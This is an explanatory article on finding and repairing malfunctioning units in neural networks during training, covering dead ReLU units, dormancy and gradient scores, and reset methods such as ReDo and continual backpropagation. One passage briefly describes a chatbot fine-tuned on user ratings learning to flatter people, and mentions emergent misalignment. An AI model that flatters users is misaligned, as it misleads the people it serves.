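# Detecting malfunctioning artificial neurons during training and correcting them before training ends

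## What it means for an artificial neuron to malfunction

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It is built from artificial neurons, or units, each a small calculation that takes in several numbers and puts out one. Large networks contain millions of units, and training adjusts them all together without anyone deciding what a particular unit should do. A unit can permanently stop responding to any input, or its numbers can grow until they disrupt the whole training run. A unit can also work well but contribute to something the developers didn't want. Engineers can look for such faults and try to correct them during training, or they can repair the network afterward.

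### How a unit computes and learns

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together and adds one further constant, the bias. This total is the pre-activation. An activation function then turns the pre-activation into the number that the unit passes on, its activation. With a single input x, a weight w and a bias b, the two steps are:

z = wx + b

a = f(z)

A very common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many recent language models have moved to smoother curves, as Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*. Those curves come close to zero for strongly negative inputs but aren't flat there. The difference matters because the simplest way for a unit to fail depends on the flat part of ReLU.

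Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. In a network that processes images, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer brings in information from other words in the text. It contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights for picking out which words matter to the current one. A feed-forward layer consists of ordinary units. Some models split it into separate blocks of units called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to only a few of them. A whole head or expert can malfunction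 in much the same way as a single unit.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers. The result is a single number, which reaches zero only if the predictions are perfect. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight: which way, and how strongly, to change that weight in order to lower the loss. In the simplest method, gradient descent, each weight then takes a step

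new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a unit with one input, the gradient is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × f′(z) × x

Here ∂L/∂a measures how much the loss changes with the unit's output, and f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at the pre-activation z. The gradient for the bias is the same without the factor x. With ReLU, the slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so when a unit outputs zero on an example, its weights and bias receive no gradient from that example.

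A neuron that outputs zero for most words is not necessarily malfunctioning, because it may be specialised for the few words that activate it. Cetin and colleagues trained language models in which more than 99% of the feed-forward activations were zero, with a negligible effect on performance. A neuron becomes a problem when it outputs zero for every word.

Developers train large models in stages. They pre-train a model on a huge and varied collection of data, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Along the way they save checkpoints, copies of the network at one moment, so they can return to an earlier state or run tests on the side. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used checkpoints to test whether language models lose plasticity, the ability to go on learning from new data.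 They trained models on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the latest checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy's updates and resumed the main run.

### How a ReLU unit dies

A ReLU unit with a weight of 0.5, a bias of 0.1 and one input that always lies between 0 and 1 has a pre-activation between 0.1 and 0.6. Because the pre-activation is always positive, the unit is active on every example and can learn from each one.

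Suppose the next example has an input of 0, ∂L/∂a is 3, and the learning rate is 0.7, which is far too high. The weight does not change, because its gradient contains the factor x = 0. The bias falls by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, from 0.1 to −2. (At a learning rate of 0.01, it would have fallen only to 0.07, and the unit would have stayed active.) The pre-activation is now 0.5x − 2, which is only −1.5 even at the largest possible input. The unit therefore outputs zero on every example. The slope f′(z) is also zero on every example, so further updates change neither the weight nor the bias. With its weight at 0.5, the unit would need a bias above −0.5 to respond to any input again, and gradient descent alone cannot move it there.

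Researchers call such a unit dead. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) define a dead unit as one that becomes inactive on the entire training set and stays so, and they explain why units die more easily than they revive. Noisy updates can move a live unit's weights into the region where the unit is inactive. The updates to those weights are then zero, so noise can't move them back out. A change elsewhere in the network can still revive the unit. If the earlier layers shifted so that the input in the example rose above 4, the unit would fire again. This seems uncommon. When Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on a collection of small photographs, the number of inactive units jumped early in training, and very few recovered later.

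A learning rate of 0.7 is unrealistically high, but real units have many inputs, and small weight changes add up. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) derives the size of the effect for Adam, a widely used optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). Adam limits the change to each weight in a single step to roughly the learning rate. If the changes to all of a unit's weights push its pre-activation in the same direction, and its inputs are around 1, the pre-activation can shift by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs. In Norton's game-playing networks, the units of one layer had 3,136 inputs each, so a learning rate of 0.001 allows a shift of about 3 in a single step, more than enough to kill the unit in the example.

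Norton has stronger evidence for another cause, inputs that lie far from zero compared with how much they vary. Each unit has a boundary between the inputs that switch it on and those that leave it off. If the inputs sit in a tight cluster far from zero, a randomly placed boundary will usually miss the cluster, so the unit will be always on or always off for these inputs.

### Mechanical and behavioural faults

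A dead unit is an example of a mechanical fault, in which a unit does no useful work or destabilises training. *TFCheck* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019), a paper on automatic checks for training programs, lists several more. Weights may stay at their starting values because a programmer forgot to connect part of the network. Units with an S-shaped activation function can saturate, meaning they sit at one end of the curve, where changing the weights hardly alters the output. Weights can also diverge, growing with each update until they overflow. *Neural Networks*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes the related problem of exploding gradients, in which large weights multiply together through the layers until the gradients are too big for training to settle. An engineer can find all of these faults by checking the network's weights, unit outputs and gradients, without knowing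 what the network is for.

A unit with a behavioural fault computes, receives gradients and helps to lower the loss, but its contribution is unwanted. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on answers that users rated highly, and users gave high ratings to flattery. A unit that makes the chatbot flatter people then does exactly what the training rewarded, and its activations and gradients may look entirely normal. Calling it faulty means judging it against a standard from outside the network. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as the failure of a system "to operate as intended by its developer or user", but developers and users may intend different things, so two people with identical measurements could reasonably disagree about whether the flattering unit is broken. Their definition of misalignment, roughly an AI's tendency to act against what people intend or value, has the same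 difficulty, since they allow that those people may be its developers, its users, a particular community or all of society.

An unwanted trait may not belong to any single unit. Researchers often look for it in a direction, a fixed combination of many units' activations that represents one concept or trait. The trait can also be much broader than the data that produced it. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to many kinds of bad behaviour.

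Mechanical faults are easier to define, but deciding what counts as a fault still takes some judgement. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT language models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the units never activated. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues deliberately encourage units to die, meaning that they always output zero, because such units can be removed without changing the result. By removing dead units as they appeared, they trained an image classifier in 81% of the usual time, although its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%.

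Norton's results show that an agent can perform well with most of a layer's units dead, but they also link dead units to slow learning. The agents learned the video game Pong through a front end with fixed random weights, so only the later layers were trained. One agent reached expert level, finishing with a score of +18.8 on a scale from −21 to +21, with just three of the 64 units in its first trained layer alive. But these agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, which moved the inputs closer to zero, 59 to 63 units survived instead of 3 to 6. The agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, which none had managed in 50 million steps on the unaltered screens. In another game, Breakout, the same subtraction kept more units alive but did not clearly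 improve the scores. One explanation that fits both games is that inputs too far from zero killed the units and, in Pong, also slowed learning, which would make the dead units at least partly a symptom.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had a similar difficulty with language models. They tracked growing weights, faulty attention heads and dormant units (those whose average activation is very small compared with that of the other units in the layer) as their models lost plasticity. None of these was clearly the cause.

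### Why the average loss can look healthy

Developers watch the loss more closely than any other number during training, but it is a poor way to find individual bad neurons, partly because other neurons can make up for a missing one. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that a network can still train and converge when some of its layers are missing by mistake, though it may lack the capacity to predict well. They use "coincidental correctness" to describe a bug that by chance produces no visible failure.

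Averaging the loss over many examples can also hide a fault. Suppose a fault doubles the loss on one example in a thousand, from 2 to 4, while ordinary training progress lowers the loss on each of the other 999 by 0.01. The average loss still falls by about 0.008, so the loss curve looks normal.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied sudden improvements that don't show in the overall loss curve. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and tracked the loss on each example separately. Grouping examples whose losses fell together let them distinguish the digit positions. To identify the skill of carrying a digit as well, they had to split each example's loss further, by the direction in which the weights were moving. They studied skills rather than faults, but an average can hide a local deterioration just as easily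 as a local gain.

The loss can be misleading when a fault is behavioural. If the training data reward flattery, a unit that produces flattery lowers the loss, so the loss curve improves as the fault grows.

Faulty chips are a different cause of error. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hardware fault can produce a wrong result without any error signal and pass it into the weights while the loss looks normal.

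### Correcting now, watching or waiting

An engineer who finds a suspicious unit during training can correct it immediately, keep watching it, or wait until training ends. Immediate correction makes the most sense when the unit is unlikely to recover on its own. The unit with a bias of −2, for example, will probably contribute nothing for the rest of training. But any intervention disturbs a run that may be going well, and the engineer may be wrong about the unit.

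How likely a silent unit is to be faulty depends on how long it has been silent, and on how much data. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, uses a toy network to illustrate that ReLU units often go dead at individual training steps but rarely stay dead throughout. This appears to contradict what Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found because the two works define "dead" differently. The toy network has no biases, so a unit that is silent for one input becomes active for an input of the opposite sign, whereas Dufort-Labbé and colleagues count a unit as dead only if it is silent across the whole training set. Silence over a few batches is therefore weak evidence of a fault. A large sample gives much better evidence, though Voita and colleagues caution that a unit that looks dead may respond to a pattern too rare to have appeared in the sample.

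*PRIME* (2026), a paper on drones that provide emergency communications, points out that a dormant unit may still receive a substantial gradient. This is a further reason to wait before repairing the unit, because the gradient is a sign that the optimiser is still moving it towards a useful state. Checkpoints also make it easier to choose between waiting and repairing, because an engineer can try a repair on a copy before changing the main run.

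Waiting until training ends to repair a neuron leaves the run undisturbed and lets developers judge the model by its final behaviour, which is what they care about for behavioural faults. But the rest of the network keeps learning in the meantime, so other neurons may adapt to a dead neuron's absence or come to depend on an unwanted one. The repair then has to deal with those neurons as well.

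## Measuring whether a unit is doing useful work

Before repairing a unit, an engineer needs a measure that separates the units worth keeping from the rest. Researchers have proposed many, some based only on how much a unit outputs and others on how later layers use that output or how much gradient the unit receives. These measures can give opposite results for the same unit, even in a layer of only four units.

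### How much a unit outputs

The strictest test counts a unit as dead if it outputs zero on every example in the dataset. Passing the whole training set through the network for each check would be slow, so Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used 512 examples, or 2,048 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The smaller sample was enough to track dead units in their image classifiers, and it needs only a few forward passes (runs of the network without a weight update). For activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, the researchers counted a unit as inactive if its output always stayed within 0.01 of zero.

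The test finds only the extreme case, a unit that outputs zero on every example. A ReLU unit that outputs 0.0001 on one example and zero on the rest passes, and so does a unit that outputs the same large number on every example.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more graded measure, the dormancy score. It divides a unit's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer:

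s = mean |a| of the unit / average of mean |a| over all units in the layer

Suppose the four units of a layer have mean absolute activations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.19 and 0.01. Dividing each by the layer average of 0.5 gives scores of 1.8, 1.8, 0.38 and 0.02. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.025, only the fourth unit is dormant, and at zero none is.

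The scores in a layer always average 1 (the paper says they sum to 1, but its formula doesn't give that result). An engineer can therefore use one threshold for layers whose activations differ greatly in size. But the score only compares a unit with the others in its layer. If all four activations shrank a thousandfold, the scores would not change. If the first unit's mean activation grew to 40, the third unit's score would drop to about 0.02 and that unit would count as dormant, although it had not changed.

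Sokar and colleagues studied game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The agents played as well as before when units with a score of zero were removed during training, which suggests that silent units mostly stay silent. This is weaker evidence about units with small positive scores. Better evidence about those units is that performance collapsed when the researchers reset random units or the highest-scoring ones, but not when they reset the lowest-scoring ones. The ranking is therefore informative, though this doesn't prove that every unit below a particular threshold is useless.

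A still cheaper measure needs no data at all. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activation by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch, then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

normalised value = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

In *Neural Rejuvenation*, Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2018) treat a unit as dead if its γ is below 1% of the largest γ in the layer. They found that removing such units had little effect on the loss. When γ is close to zero, the scaled and shifted value is close to β whatever the input, so this measure, unlike the dormancy score, can catch a unit stuck at a constant, non-zero output.

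However, the network must have such a layer, and γ seldom falls that far by itself. Qiao and colleagues expect that every unit would probably pass their test in ordinary training, so they add a penalty on large scales to the loss and strengthen it until enough units fall below the cut-off. The number of dead units then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, so it is a poor estimate of how many units would have failed without it.

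### What the next layer receives

A small output can still matter if later units multiply it by large weights. The contribution utility, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use to choose units for resetting, takes this into account. At every update, they multiply the unit's absolute activation by the sum of its absolute outgoing weights and add the result to a running average:

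u ← λu + (1 − λ) × |a| × Σ|w_out|

The decay rate, λ, is 0.99, so an observation loses half its influence after about 69 updates. The calculation adds little work because the network has already computed the activation.

Suppose the fourth unit in the example has an outgoing weight of 100 and the other three have weights of 1. The products are 0.9, 0.9, 0.19 and 1.0. The fourth unit, the only dormant one, now ranks highest, and the third ranks lowest.

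Such a large disagreement may be unusual. Sokar and colleagues compared the two measures in their game-playing agents, resetting units on the same schedule, and got similar results with both. They cautioned that a general conclusion would need a more thorough analysis.

The contribution utility is misleading for new units. A unit that Dohare and colleagues have just reset has outgoing weights of zero, so its utility is also zero, and the algorithm would immediately reset it again. They therefore exempt each new unit from resets for a fixed number of updates, 100 in one experiment and 1,000 in another.

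It is also too generous to units with a nearly constant output. Suppose the second unit fires on every input, with an output of 0.85 on half of them and 0.95 on the other half. The next layer could get almost the same effect by adding 0.9 to a bias. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, had dealt with this by subtracting the unit's average output ā first:

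|a − ā| × Σ|w_out|

The second unit's score then falls from 0.9 to 0.05. This version of the score is also divided by the sum of the unit's absolute incoming weights, because a unit with small incoming weights can change its function faster. The 2024 paper uses the simpler formula, but *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) again subtracts an average, this time over the current batch.

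Units with an S-shaped activation function need a different formula. A tanh unit outputs numbers between −1 and 1, so a large activation can mean that the unit is saturated. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) replaces |a| with 1 − a², the slope of tanh at that point. This factor favours units that can still change, but it is also at its maximum for a unit that always outputs zero.

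### Replacing a unit with its average

All of these scores are indirect. A more direct approach is to take away what a unit contributes and see how much the loss changes. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, fixes the unit's pre-activation at its average over a validation sample (examples kept apart from training) and adds up the changes in loss:

mean replacement penalty = Σ |loss with z fixed at its average − ordinary loss|

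The sum runs over the examples in the sample. It uses absolute values because an improvement on some examples could otherwise cancel out damage on others. Evci calls a unit dead if its penalty is close to zero. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes units with a constant non-zero output and units whose outgoing weights are all zero.

The penalty is expensive because it requires a separate forward pass for every unit. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, has almost 300,000 of them. Evci therefore uses an approximation based on the gradient at the unit's pre-activation:

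mean replacement saliency = Σ |(average z − z) × ∂L/∂z|

Backpropagation already computes ∂L/∂z, so a single backward pass gives the saliency of every unit. The approximation assumes the loss changes linearly as z moves to its average, so it is less accurate when z is far from its average. In Evci's experiments, it sometimes ranked units in the wrong order but usually separated the damaged units from the healthy ones.

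Evci also tested the measures on a small network that classified handwritten digits, replacing the outputs of half the units in one layer with their averages. In a layer of 256 units, choosing units by the exact penalty generally raised the loss least, followed by the saliency and then the size of the incoming weights. The choice of measure made little difference in a layer of eight units, where the measures appeared to give the same four.

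Even the exact penalty can understate a unit's usefulness. It is measured by removing one unit at a time, so if either of two units could do the same job alone, both can score low even though the network needs one of them. It also measures only the effect on the current loss, so a new unit that is just starting to learn something useful gets a low penalty.

### How often a unit fires

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, ignore the size of the output and count how often a ReLU unit is on. In a batch of n examples, the firing rate is

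ρ = number of examples with z ≥ 0 / n

They smooth out differences between batches with a running average, where λ is again a decay rate:

ρ̄ ← λρ̄ + (1 − λ)ρ

An activation rate near 0 indicates a dead or nearly dead unit, while a rate near 1 indicates a unit that is always on. An always-on unit passes on a weighted sum of its inputs as if it had no activation function. It still receives gradients and may have a high dormancy score, but it no longer helps the network respond differently to different kinds of input.

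The argument for the measure comes from information theory. Whether a unit is on or off carries at most one bit of information about the input, and only if the unit fires half the time. At a firing rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits. But adding up the bits for separate units can overstate how much information a layer carries, since two units that always fire together carry no more than one of them alone.

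In a long series of image-classification tasks, Robine and colleagues found that most units' firing rates dropped towards zero as an ordinary network's accuracy fell. Resetting units with low dormancy scores left few units with near-zero firing rates, but many of the others fired on 75 to 95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies they tried. This is good evidence that the firing rate captures something the dormancy score misses.

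The evidence that unbalanced firing rates cause poor learning is weaker. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2024) cites earlier work showing that for any known correlate of plasticity loss, including inactive units, researchers can construct an experiment in which the correlation reverses. The firing rate also doesn't measure the sizes of the activations and outgoing weights, so a unit that fires half the time can look ideal even if it has almost no effect on the next layer.

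### How much gradient a unit receives

During training, it may matter less what a unit contributes now than whether it can still learn. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, use the same kind of ratio as the dormancy score, but with gradients:

G = mean |gradient| of the unit / average of mean |gradient| over all units in the layer

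The gradient has to include the slope f′(z), as ∂L/∂z does. The gradient at the output, ∂L/∂a, can be large even for a dead unit, because later layers could use its output if it had any. Training computes these gradients anyway, so the score adds very little time and does not require storing every unit's activations.

In a plain ReLU network, a dead unit scores zero on both measures. Liu and colleagues argue that activations become misleading in newer designs. Some networks add the outputs of several branches before applying the activation function, so the resulting activation doesn't show how much a unit in one branch contributed. With other activation functions, a small output doesn't always mean a small slope; tanh, for instance, is steepest where its output is zero. Normalisation layers are also a problem because they rescale a unit's value using statistics that may depend on other units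 in the layer.

The researchers tested this on a simulated dog learning to walk, controlled by a network with branches and normalisation. The dormancy score selected many units that still had large gradients and missed many with small ones. This shows only that the two measures disagree, because the researchers used the gradient to define which units had lost the ability to learn. In a second, more convincing test, they removed the units that each measure had selected, and removing those with low gradient scores caused only a minimal loss of performance. They also followed 1,000 units with gradient scores below 0.0095, and none rose above that level during training. Their experiments did not include large transformers, so it is unclear how well the gradient score works for language models.

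Evci found in 2018 that a unit with almost no gradient can still matter to the output. To kill units on purpose, Evci trained a small image classifier with batch normalisation and made one unit's weights jump by multiplying their learning rate by 100 on ten separate steps. The mean replacement penalty dropped sharply for one unit, while other units reacted differently. The training loss did not visibly change in any of these cases.

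The larger weights also made the unit's pre-activations vary more. Batch normalisation divides by that variation, which shrinks the gradient reaching the weights. Evci concluded that such a unit can be "frozen", receiving almost no gradient, while the rest of the network still uses its output. In another run, however, a damaged unit with a very low penalty ended up with more gradient than it had in the undisturbed run.

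These were single units in a small network, but the reason for the mismatch is general. A gradient measures how the loss would change if the unit changed. A unit that already works well may need no further change and so receive little gradient. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such units were uncommon among those they removed. Still, it seems sensible to check a low-gradient unit's mean replacement penalty before erasing it.

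The size of a unit's weights matters as well, because a gradient that would transform a unit with small weights may hardly affect one with large weights. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, therefore divide the size of the gradient by the size of the unit's incoming weights:

relative update = ‖gradient of incoming weights‖ / ‖incoming weights‖

They average this over time and call a unit stagnant if the result is below a quarter of its layer's average. In networks that learned to coordinate several players in a game, the number of stagnant units changed over time differently from the numbers of units flagged by the dormancy and gradient scores. The researchers also made units stagnant artificially, by altering the units' gradients without changing their outputs, and the network's errors in a simple game grew with the number of stagnant units. Few of the other measures have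 this kind of causal evidence.

### The four units compared

In the example, let the first and third units fire on half of all inputs and the fourth on one in a hundred. For the gradient score, assume that the layer feeds a single later unit whose gradient has the same size on every input.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Output when firing | 1.8 | 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.38 | 1 |
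| Mean absolute activation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Dormancy score | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Activation × outgoing weight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| The same after subtracting the average activation | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.98 |
| Gradient score | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

An engineer who used the dormancy score would reset unit 4, which could ruin the network's answers on the one input in a hundred where that unit adds 100 to the later unit's pre-activation. Multiplying by the outgoing weight makes unit 3 the weakest. Evci's saliency would rank the units in the same order if it used average activations instead of average pre-activations. Subtracting the average before multiplying makes unit 2 the weakest. The firing rate flags units 2 and 4, for opposite reasons, and the gradient score flags none of the units.

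Unit 2 is the best candidate for removal, provided that the engineer adds its average contribution to the later unit's bias. But none of the four units has stopped learning.

### Choosing the sample, the window and the threshold

Unit 4 also shows how a unit that responds only to rare inputs can be mistaken for a dead one. It has a 53% chance of never firing in a random sample of 64 examples, the number that Sokar and colleagues used for most of their game-playing agents. With 512 examples, the chance is only 0.6%. A unit that fires on one input in a thousand has a 94% chance of never firing in 64 examples, a 60% chance in 512 and a 13% chance in 2,048.

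Sokar and colleagues found roughly the same percentage of dormant units with samples of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 examples. This suggests that rarely firing units had little effect on the total in their agents, but it does not show that each sample identified the same units. A language model may well have more specialised units than a game-playing agent, because it has to deal with rare words and names.

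A larger sample solves the problem for the zero-output test but not for the dormancy score, which averages a few strong responses with many zeros. Unit 4 would score 0.02 even with unlimited data.

A running average also depends on how quickly it discounts past updates. With a decay rate of 0.99, a unit that fires on one update in a thousand loses more than 99.99% of its score between firings. A slower decay would preserve more of the score but take longer to show that a unit had died. The data may also change during training. If a model trains on French for a long stretch, a unit that responds only to German will look idle, and its contribution utility will not reflect its earlier usefulness.

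Farias and Jozefiak avoid a single window for all units by comparing each unit with its own past. They record how many examples usually pass between one firing and the next. If the current silence is so long that, judging by this record, a gap of at least that length would be very improbable, they treat the unit as dead. When a unit fires independently with probability p on each example, the chance of a silence of at least k examples is

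(1 − p)^k

A unit that fires on half of all examples has about a 0.1% chance of staying silent for ten in a row, while a unit that fires once in a thousand examples has the same chance of staying silent for about 6,900. Any fixed limit on silence will therefore be too slow for the first unit or too hasty for the second. Farias and Jozefiak prove that, as the two firing rates move apart, the error rate of even the best fixed limit can grow to any multiple of their own test's. Their method relies on each unit continuing to fire about as often as it has before, so if German text disappears from the data, a unit that responds to German will exceed its usual gap and appear dead.

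For most of the other measures, someone has to choose a threshold. Sokar and colleagues mainly used 0.1 because their agents performed better with it than with 0 or 0.025. That is a reasonable way to tune a repair method, but it doesn't show that a unit scoring 0.09 is faulty. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Resetting a useful unit destroys something the network has learned, whereas overlooking a dead one only wastes capacity until the next check, so it makes sense to start with a low threshold and examine borderline units on more data.

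## Repairing idle units while training continues

After detecting an idle unit, the training program has to change it without damaging what the rest of the network has learned. Most methods give the unit new random weights, similar to those it started with. Others correct its existing weights or continually adjust every unit so that fewer become idle.

### Early repair routines

Povey (2012), in *nnet2/nnet-fix.h*, describes a repair routine for Kaldi, an open-source speech-recognition toolkit. For units with an S-shaped activation function, it compares the average slope of the function over the training data with the steepest slope the function can have. An average below 10% of the maximum means that the unit is saturated, so the routine halves its parameters. An average above 75% means that the unit stays on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, where it does little more than a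 linear function could, so the routine doubles them. (One comment in the file gives the opposite rule for saturated units, but larger parameters would only saturate them further.)

For example, a tanh unit whose pre-activations are all 3 or −3 has a slope of about 0.01. Halving its weights and bias moves the pre-activations to 1.5 or −1.5 and raises the slope to about 0.18, which is inside the permitted range. This also changes the unit's output, and the file describes no matching change to the outgoing weights, so the later layers have to adapt.

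If a ReLU unit always outputs zero or nearly zero, the routine redraws its parameters at random and raises the bias, by 1 by default. That could be too little for the dead unit in the earlier example, which had a bias of −2, because at a bias of −1 it would still output zero unless its new weight was above 1.

Qiao and colleagues designed Neural Rejuvenation, their 2018 method for image classifiers, so that a repair leaves the working units' outputs unchanged. It strengthens its penalty on large scales until the working units account for less than half of the network's parameters. It then deletes the dead units and widens every layer by the same factor, until the network returns to its original size or amount of computation. If the factor is 1.5, a layer with 80 surviving units grows to 120 and a layer with 40 grows to 60. This assumes that layers with more surviving units need more capacity.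 Weights between new units start at random values, and all weights between old and new units start at zero.

This method reduced the error of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, from 24.30% to 22.79% on ImageNet with about the same amount of computation, though training took up to 20% longer. The revived units don't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also let old and new units adjust the strength of each other's signals.

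A test on a smaller network separates some of these effects. The ordinary version had an error of 32.13%, and rejuvenation without the extra features reduced it to about 30.7%. When the researchers trained a new network from scratch with the layer sizes that rejuvenation had produced, the error was 31.26%. Better layer sizes alone may therefore explain about 0.9 of the 1.4 percentage points gained.

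### Resetting dormant units

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", keeps the shape of the network fixed. In most of their game-playing agents, Sokar and colleagues ran a check every 1,000 updates. The program computed each unit's dormancy score on 64 examples, and for every unit with a score of 0.1 or less it did two things:

1. It redrew the incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training.
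2. It set the outgoing weights to zero.

Setting the outgoing weights to zero prevents the new random unit from disturbing later layers. If the old unit was completely dead, the network's output doesn't change. If the old unit had a small output, the change is usually small, but it can be serious if the old outgoing weights were large. When the researchers gave the outgoing weights random values instead, the agents did worse on a set of five games.

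A unit whose outgoing weights are zero can still learn, but its incoming weights receive no gradient until the second update at the earliest. The gradient for an outgoing weight is the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient at the next unit's pre-activation, so the outgoing weights can change as soon as the unit is active. The gradient for the incoming weights passes back through the outgoing weights, so it is zero until those change.

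The repair also needs to change the bias. In the example of the dead unit, a new incoming weight of 0.8 would not revive it if the bias stayed at −2.

The published algorithm stops there, but an engineer who uses Adam should also reset the optimiser's records for the unit. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, usually with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999. In the middle of a run, its step is roughly

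step = η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate. After a long silence, both averages are close to zero. When the revived unit receives its first gradient g, m becomes 0.1g and v becomes 0.001g², so the step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to more than six times the learning rate within a dozen updates. Steps of that size could kill the unit again.

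New networks avoid the problem because Adam corrects for averages that started at zero. This correction depends on a count of updates and has faded by the middle of a run, so repairing a unit requires restarting the count for the affected weights as well as clearing their averages. Dohare and colleagues reduced a similar problem in their reinforcement-learning experiments by setting both decay rates to 0.99, which makes the first step after a period of zero gradients only a tenth of the learning rate.

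ReDo helped most when agents made many updates from little experience. Sokar and colleagues trained agents on 17 Atari video games and varied the number of updates per step of play. Raising this number from the usual 0.25 to 2 made the ordinary agents' performance collapse, while agents with ReDo improved. With the same total number of updates, ReDo agents that made one update per step scored about as well as ordinary agents with four times as much playing experience. ReDo also did better than weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, and better than regularly resetting a whole layer.

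Units in these agents seem to go dormant mainly because the training targets keep changing. The agents learn to predict future rewards, and their targets depend partly on their own changing predictions. To test this explanation, the researchers trained an image classifier on a fixed set of photographs. The number of dormant units fell during training when the labels stayed the same, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels. ReDo may therefore be less useful in ordinary training on fixed data.

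It also helps less when the network has spare capacity. On four simulated robots, ReDo maintained performance but didn't improve it. The researchers suspected that the networks were larger than the tasks required, so they halved the width for one robot. At that width, the average return was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it, but the uncertainties were 953 and 648, so this is weak support for their explanation.

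### Replacing a few units all the time

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces a small share of units throughout training, without using a threshold to decide which units are faulty. At each update, it counts the units in a layer that are old enough to be replaced, multiplies this number by a replacement rate and adds the result to a running total. When the total passes 1, it resets the eligible unit with the lowest contribution utility and subtracts 1 from the total. As in ReDo, the reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

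In one experiment, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the total grew by about 0.005 per update and the program reset one unit roughly every 200 updates. Over the whole run of about a million updates, the layer had some 5,400 resets, an average of about ten per unit. Many of them were probably resets of recent replacements that had never become useful, while the strongest units stayed in place.

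The researchers tested the method on thousands of small tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart. An ordinary network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it was at best slightly better than a linear model. With continual backpropagation, the network still performed well after 5,000 tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network. This is good evidence that the resets preserved useful learning, since a new network has its full ability to learn but no earlier learning to build on.

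In a second test, a classifier began with five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and received five more at a time until it had all 100. The ordinary network's final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all the classes. Continual backpropagation removed this gap.

The method was less effective on its own in reinforcement learning. Under standard training, a simulated four-legged robot got better at walking over about the first 3 million steps of training, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. With continual backpropagation and mild weight decay, it kept improving for all 50 million steps. Without weight decay, the results of continual backpropagation depended heavily on the settings.

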